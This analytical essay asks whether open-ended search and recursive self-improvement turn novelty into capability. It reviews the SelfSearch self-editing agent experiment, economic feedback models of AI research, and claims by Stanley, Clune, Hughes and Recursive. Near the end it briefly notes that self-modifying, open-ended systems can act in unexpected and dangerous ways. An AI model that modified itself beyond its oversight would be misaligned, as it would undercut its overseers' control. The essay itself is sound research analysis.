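Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) report in *SelfSearch* that an agent can improve by revising itself without seeing any task scores. This is unexpected if selection is necessary to turn variety into skill, because the agent's changes should then have no consistent direction. The agent receives an editable copy of its own code and records of earlier attempts at self-modification, including the reasoning, the actions and what went wrong. It decides what to change, edits the copy and checks that it works. The edited copy then makes the next revision.

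Yang and colleagues ran two such lineages side by side for ten generations, each able to read the other's latest record. They scored the final agents on programming and computing tasks only after the search had finished, and did not pick the best agents found during the search. The table gives the average success rate of the two final agents, in per cent.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6, before | GPT-5.6, after | DeepSeek V4, before | DeepSeek V4, after |
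|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | 75.0 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | 53.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 43.8 | 50.0 | 65.2 | 72.5 |

All six averages rose, although one of the DeepSeek agents got slightly worse on the multilingual tasks. The search with DeepSeek cost $4.03. Two searches that did use scores, from ten development tasks, cost about twice as much with DeepSeek and produced broadly similar agents.

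This challenges the idea that a search must score its variants on the tasks it is meant to improve at, but it does not show that improvement needs no selection. Within each generation, the agent tried its edits, ran local checks and decided what to keep. It was also instructed to use observed outcomes to decide what to retain, revise or remove. Selection happened before a new agent was complete rather than in a contest between finished agents.

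The language model's training supplied the judgement behind those decisions. The agents built tools for, among other things, viewing a range of lines and replacing an exact piece of text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these tools resemble designs already known to help coding agents. A model that has learned what good programming tools look like proposes useful changes far more often than random mutation does, so it can work with a weaker filter. People also helped by adapting the starting agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and refining the prompts during pilot searches, though without consulting benchmark scores. Success on programming tasks does not show that the method would work for tasks unlike self-modification.

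Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback by repeating the search with the original agent making every revision, so that improvements accumulated in the code but not in the agent editing it. On SWE-bench Verified, the full method solved 4 more tasks in 240 attempts than this version with GPT and 7 more with DeepSeek. Both differences are in the direction feedback would produce, but they are small and each comes from one search. Yang and colleagues leave open how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

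The GPT agents' later changes also show how a search can improve its own tools without improving at anything else. In the last three generations, both lineages worked on better ways to read the records of earlier edits, but the final agents did not use the record reader on any of the 269 test tasks. Such a tool could still lead to better revisions later, but Yang and colleagues scored only the starting and final agents, so their results cannot show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

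### Measuring feedback in AI research

AI companies run a much larger version of this loop, in which models help people to build the next models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it would produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

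$$\text{return to research}\times\text{effect of capability on research}\times\text{effect of algorithms on capability}>1.$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and take the effect of algorithms on capability to be about 6.5. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

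The figure for the actual effect comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic introduced its coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three quantities then gives $a \approx 0.56$ in the toy model. On this estimate, feedback makes AI research faster but is too weak to sustain acceleration.

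Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold figure is probably too high because it rests on people's own impressions. But the conclusion is sensitive to other inputs. If the whole gain had come during the last 8 of those 16 points, the recent effect would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, which would put the 9% estimate above it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

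Two of the paper's co-authors work at METR, which measures AI capabilities. In a METR (2026) note, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their assessment is fair because one plausible substitution can reverse the estimate. The paper itself concludes that the feedback is probably getting stronger.

More recent figures mostly describe how much researchers use AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But spending is an input,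 and a company could spend a hundred times as much on agents without doing research a hundred times as fast. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are also a poor measure of research progress.

Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial that measures how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. A trial inside one company could miss part of the feedback, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories in Burtsev's extended model each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so together they can sustain amplification that neither could sustain alone.

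Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop even after it passes the threshold. Ideas still need testing, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. AI may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples, and discusses the view that current agents take only the low-hanging fruit.

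Uneven progress can produce a temporary speedup. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needs no compute, total compute falls only by half. The other stage then limits further progress until AI can improve it too.

The loop could also accelerate without making AI much better at most other work. The feedback requires only the skills that improve AI algorithms, and these could improve quickly while broader abilities improve slowly, perhaps because good data for them is scarce. An agent could then get faster and faster at optimising code while its average score on a wide set of fixed tasks changed little. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in software, mathematics, games and other areas where a computer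 can easily check the answer, but they add that a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that then improves everything else.

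## Whether advocates of open-ended search confuse the two

Advocates of open-ended search confuse novelty with capability if they treat an endless supply of new artifacts as a guarantee of growing skill. Three texts that did much to set out the modern case for such search mostly avoid this mistake. The mistake is easier to find in short definitions and company announcements, which leave out the qualifications.

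### A path to AI, or the path

In their 2017 essay, Stanley and colleagues wrote that "open-endedness could even be a path to AI, or the path to AI", because open-ended evolution had already produced human intelligence. They were more confident about novelty. They thought people could probably write a program that keeps inventing, because a process like evolution may be simpler to describe than a product like the brain.

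They also conceded that novelty can continue without being worth anything, since a robot can go on producing new, jittery paths almost forever, and Geb, the artificial world that passed the activity test, showed observers little of interest. They imagined running Brant and Stanley's evolving mazes for a billion years and finding mazes the size of the solar system, with robots able to solve them. They were unsure whether this would satisfy the field's most ambitious aims. If tested on a broad set of fixed tasks, those robots would excel at mazes and fail at almost everything else.

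One of the essay's four proposed conditions for open-endedness is selection by a minimal criterion, which does not reward improvement above the minimum. Stanley and colleagues offer no argument for transfer, and they describe a general open-ended system as a creative wanderer more than a problem solver. They only speculate about feedback, noting that evolution produced minds and minds invented science, which might produce an AI that starts new open-ended processes of its own.

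### Clune's endless music

Clune separates the two goals in *AI-GAs*. He writes that an open-ended algorithm could produce musical innovations forever without producing general AI, while an algorithm with the goal of passing the Turing test could produce general AI and then halt. He also thinks that rewarding novelty alone is unlikely to repeat what happened on Earth, where faster cheetahs replaced slower ones within the same niche. He therefore argues for selection and recommends quality-diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites to provide it.

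Clune treats transfer as an unsolved design problem. His system needs a program that generates training environments, and he does not know how to reward that program. His most promising candidate would reward it for an environment if agents from earlier environments learn the new one faster than new agents do, provided the experienced agents still have something to learn. Suppose a new agent needs 100 hours to master an obstacle course. The course qualifies if an experienced agent needs 60 hours, but not if the experienced agent also needs 100 or can already finish the course perfectly.

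This rule would directly favour transfer, but only between environments the system had made, so a long series of related mazes could satisfy it. Clune also sees this difficulty, and calls keeping the environments relevant to real problems a major open question.

Clune's argument for feedback is weaker. The outer search is supposed to discover better learning algorithms so that the agents it produces learn quickly, but the search itself could stay as slow as before. Clune still describes the project as an attempt to start a "runaway process" that leads to intelligence superior to our own. He thinks this approach is more likely to produce general AI first than building it by hand, though he is highly uncertain.

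### Two claims about superintelligence

Hughes and colleagues make one claim about what superintelligence must be like and another about how to build it. The first is that any artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended. They argue that human society gains knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses people must be capable of it too.

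If that is right, superintelligence requires open-endedness, but it does not follow that an open-ended system will become superintelligent.

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness also creates a problem for their claim that superintelligence must be open-ended. Under that definition, a system is open-ended only for an observer who can keep learning from it. They say that a system whose creations people could no longer understand would stop being open-ended, as AlphaZero would for an average player. A superintelligence might be such a system. It would still outperform everyone, but it would not be open-ended for humans, whom they treat as the most important observers. They allow that it might still be open-ended in its own judgement. The claim therefore has to rely on a non-human observer or be narrowed, for example to superintelligence that people can understand and use.

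Their second claim is that adding open-endedness to foundation models "offers a path towards ASI", perhaps with only a few steps remaining. They base this on combining the two, not on novelty alone. They call foundation models and open-endedness "orthogonal dimensions", meaning that a system can have either without the other. The foundation model contributes general ability and a guide to what people find interesting, and the open-ended algorithm keeps producing new knowledge to learn from.

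They argue more fully for selection than for the other two ingredients, and model it on the scientific method. The system would form hypotheses and test them against a source of evidence. They mostly assume transfer, hoping that enough generated tasks will produce agents that adapt to unseen tasks. AdA is evidence for this, but only within simulated worlds. On feedback, they say a self-improving model needs a scalable way to evaluate its own performance, and cite early work in which models criticise or correct their own output.

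They also warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system may disappear into "obscure theorems" or "useless proteins". They would have no reason to worry about this if they thought that novelty guaranteed capability. They write that directing such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended is an open problem, so one of the "few remaining steps" on their path is still unsolved.

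### When "open-ended" comes to mean "ever more capable"

Some authors include capability in the meaning of "open-ended". The abstract of the 2019 POET paper, which Amplify Partners' *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence* reproduces, uses the term to mean the potential to create "increasingly complex capabilities without bound". Clune, Lehman and Stanley were three of the paper's four authors. But POET could vary only a few features of an obstacle course, so its agents had a limited range of skills to learn.

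*Hyperagents* defines open-endedness as the ability to keep inventing "new, interesting, and increasingly complex artifacts", citing both Stanley and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues. The formal definition by Hughes and colleagues requires novelty and learnability, but not complexity in the ordinary sense. A stronger definition is legitimate, but it takes more evidence to satisfy. It would be a mistake to show that a system satisfies the weaker definition, call it open-ended, and then assume it also produces the increasing complexity that the stronger definition requires.

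*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) moves quickly from an endless stream of increasingly complex tasks to AI systems that "continuously expand their capabilities" and might lead to superintelligence. That step requires skills learned on some tasks to transfer to others. In its more modest example, a project called Rainbow Teaming, models found their own weaknesses, generated data to address them and improved through further training. The search targeted known weaknesses, so the usefulness of the new data did not have to come from novelty alone.

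The strongest wording comes from Recursive, a company that Clune co-founded with Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors, and several others. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes Recursive's announcement that the fastest route to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". On its website, Recursive says of the processes that led from the first replicating molecule to the Moon landings: "They have no ceiling and keep innovating forever." Nobody has observed either the absence of a ceiling or endless innovation, and endless innovation would not establish that there is no ceiling, because a process can keep innovating below one.

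Recursive describes its actual work more carefully. According to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, the company's AI proposes ideas, runs experiments, validates the results and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment. Validation is a form of selection, and using results to choose experiments could provide feedback. The plan therefore does not rely on novelty alone, though evidence is needed to show whether the validation and feedback work well enough.

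### Evolution as an existence proof

The most common defence of open-ended search is that it has worked once, in biological evolution. In *AI-GAs*, Clune calls Darwinian evolution an "existence proof" and says learning as much as possible automatically is the only approach we know can work. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement about a company it invested in, likewise calls biology "living proof of what is possible".

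Evolution proves that a process with no understanding can produce human intelligence. This refutes the view that intelligence can come only from a designer who understands it, but it does not show how often such a process succeeds.

Clune quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who observed that people had been able to study only one evolving system. Anyone who can study that system must live where it produced intelligence. Suppose life exists on 10²⁰ planets. If evolution leads to intelligence on one in ten of them, observers arise on 10¹⁹ planets. If it does so on one in a trillion, they arise on 10⁸. In both cases, every observer lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. But a programmer who started one equally good run would have a 10% chance of producing intelligence in the first case and a one-in-a-trillion chance in the second. Shulman and Bostrom examined other evidence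 that may help to tell these cases apart.

Evolution also relied on selection. Every ancestor of every living organism managed to reproduce, usually in competition with others, in a physical world that nobody had to program. Evolution therefore shows that variation under constant, demanding selection can produce intelligence, but it does not support a search that keeps whatever is different. Even with that selection, most lineages never produced anything like human intelligence.

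Clune describes the computation that evolution needed as "unfathomable", and hopes that researchers can use orders of magnitude less by copying only evolution's essential principles. On Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, simulating the evolution of nervous systems in a year on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would require cutting the computation by 13 to 26 orders of magnitude. The reduction they thought possible from avoiding evolution's waste might be enough or might fall far short.

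GV compares the task to building aircraft, which fly much faster than birds because people came to understand aerodynamics. The analogy is odd for a search that is supposed to succeed without understanding, because engineers who study flight and then design an aircraft are doing what Allen and Greaves thought AI researchers would have to do.

These limits weaken the inference from evolution, but they do not show that intelligence is rare or that a computer search needs billions of years. Observation selection only removes a reason for confidence. A programmer can also add selection pressure and aim it at reasoning much more directly than nature did.

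### When the simple novelties run out

Another defence, which Lehman and Stanley made for novelty search, is that a search must produce complex artifacts once it has used up the simple ones. This argument can be made exact by measuring an artifact's complexity as the number of bits needed to describe it. There are $2^{n+1}-1$ binary strings of at most $n$ bits, counting the empty string, and each can describe at most one artifact. A search that never stops producing different artifacts must therefore eventually produce some that need more than $n$ bits, whatever $n$ is, so complexity in this sense grows without limit.

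But the growth can be extremely slow. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 39 bits or fewer, so a search could produce a trillion different artifacts that can each be described in fewer than 40 bits. A long description is also not evidence of skill, as the long, irregular paths in Hintze's model showed.

The defence works better in environments where novelty requires skill. Clune imagines robots in a simulated San Francisco that earn rewards for reaching new places. They would have to learn to walk, avoid obstacles, climb stairs, open doors and eventually pick locks. This would probably teach them a lot for a while, but a robot that found a flat road out of the city could keep reaching new places just by walking, much as the robots did in the maze with two missing walls.

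Clune also reports mixed results on whether these skills carry over. In one of his earlier studies, novelty search produced general movement skills that transferred to new environments, but the resulting networks adapted no faster to new tasks, contrary to the idea that novelty search makes its products easier to improve. He thinks the question needs more research.

### Models with a sense of what matters

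Advocates of open-ended search have most recently answered the worry about worthless novelty by turning to foundation models. Hughes and colleagues argue that these models have learned what people find interesting from a vast amount of human writing, and can use this to direct a search. Hughes developed the idea further in a talk reported in Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), proposing that language models should suggest theories that could turn out to be false, write experiments to test them, and use the results to improve.

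The experiments matter because they can show that an idea the model rates highly doesn't work. Si and colleagues' tests of research ideas showed that a proposal can impress expert reviewers but disappoint when carried out. The model's ratings would then save effort by narrowing down which ideas to test, but they wouldn't settle which ideas are good.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, raise a harder problem, which they call the verifier gap. They consider a system that invents new concepts. In their account, a concept is worth having if it shortens the combined solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own description, and if it also brings some previously unreachable tasks within reach. Suppose ten tasks each have a solution 15 units long. A concept that takes 20 units to define and shortens each solution to 10 reduces the total from 150 to 120. If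 it helped with only one task, it would save 5 units, fewer than the 20 needed to define it.

A new concept can be hard to judge because the tasks that would justify it may not exist yet. Cao and Yang give entropy as an example. Its value became clear through theories and technologies that the concept made possible, so a judge who knew only the older problems could have undervalued it. A language model trained on existing writing could undervalue a new concept for a similar reason.

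Cao and Yang suggest keeping apparently useless concepts for longer, as scientists do when many of them follow their own curiosity. That would protect stepping stones, but a filter loose enough to keep a future concept like entropy would also keep many that never become useful. Their objection is strongest for new scientific concepts and weaker for tasks like writing faster code, where the result can be timed immediately.

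*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists research taste and the choice of problems among the abilities current systems lack. It also describes a first formal theory of taste, in which a task is interesting if it is likely to lead to further progress in compressing what the system knows. A benchmark based on this theory could test whether taste improves along with other abilities. For now, the claim that foundation models know what matters is plausible for topics people have written a lot about, but much less certain at the frontier of knowledge.

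### Large gains without unbounded ones

The best reply to the whole objection is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, does not need unbounded growth. A system that became a thousand times better than people at research and then stopped improving would still transform the world.

Even gains that shrink from the start can add up to a great deal. Suppose the first round of self-improvement doubles some measure of research ability, and each later round brings only a fraction $r$ of the previous round's doublings. The total number of doublings is then

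$$1+r+r^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

If $r=0.8$, the total is 5 doublings, or a 32-fold improvement. If $r=0.95$, it is 20 doublings, or about a million-fold improvement. Both processes slow down every round and have a ceiling, but their consequences are very different.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that no single physical system can be an unlimited source of novelty, because every physical system is finite. This is correct but not very informative, since even a memory of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible states. A computer that visited a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all. Hughes and colleagues allow for physical limits by calling a system "finitely open-ended" if it keeps producing learnable novelty up to a stated time.

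The reply succeeds against critics who point to a ceiling without saying how high it is. It does not justify inferring capability from novelty, because the random string and the open maze show that endless novelty need not bring even a small gain. An advocate of large gains still has to show that selection, transfer and feedback will work until the system reaches the claimed level, which is easier than showing that they will work forever. Advocates who literally mean that the process has no ceiling must show that they will work forever.

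### Where the critics overreach

Showing that novelty does not imply capability refutes an argument for self-improving AI, but it does not show that self-improving AI will fail. A critic who concludes that there will be no progress because progress is not guaranteed makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction. OpenSIR improved on held-out tests with the help of a reward for diversity, and Core War programs became stronger against opponents they had never faced, though neither result depended on a guarantee of progress.

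Some criticisms also judge open-ended search by a standard other than capability. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) argues that open-endedness is insufficient for creativity because exploration does not by itself bring responsibility or values. That may be a good account of creativity, but it is not evidence about capability, since evolution produced the human brain without any sense of responsibility.

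Besides the lack of research taste, the stronger sceptical case in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* includes the claims that models get worse when they train on their own output without any outside signal, and that computing power and physical limits may prevent explosive growth. The claim about self-training does not apply to a search that checks its results against experiments or a proof checker. The survey also notes that none of the sceptics' results limits what bounded self-improvement could achieve under human direction, which it considers close to how leading AI companies already work.

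Open-ended search can be risky even if it does not lead to unbounded capability, because a system can do something unexpected and dangerous without being more capable than the one before it. Clune says in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative and can surprise people.

Finally, the gap between novelty and capability does not support the complexity brake, which is a claim about how quickly improvements become harder to find. The gap concerns what follows from a supply of new artifacts. A search could produce little novelty and still improve quickly if most of its few proposals were good. To defend the brake, a critic would have to show that difficulty grows faster than better tools and methods can offset it, and the estimates by Cunningham and colleagues do not settle whether it does.
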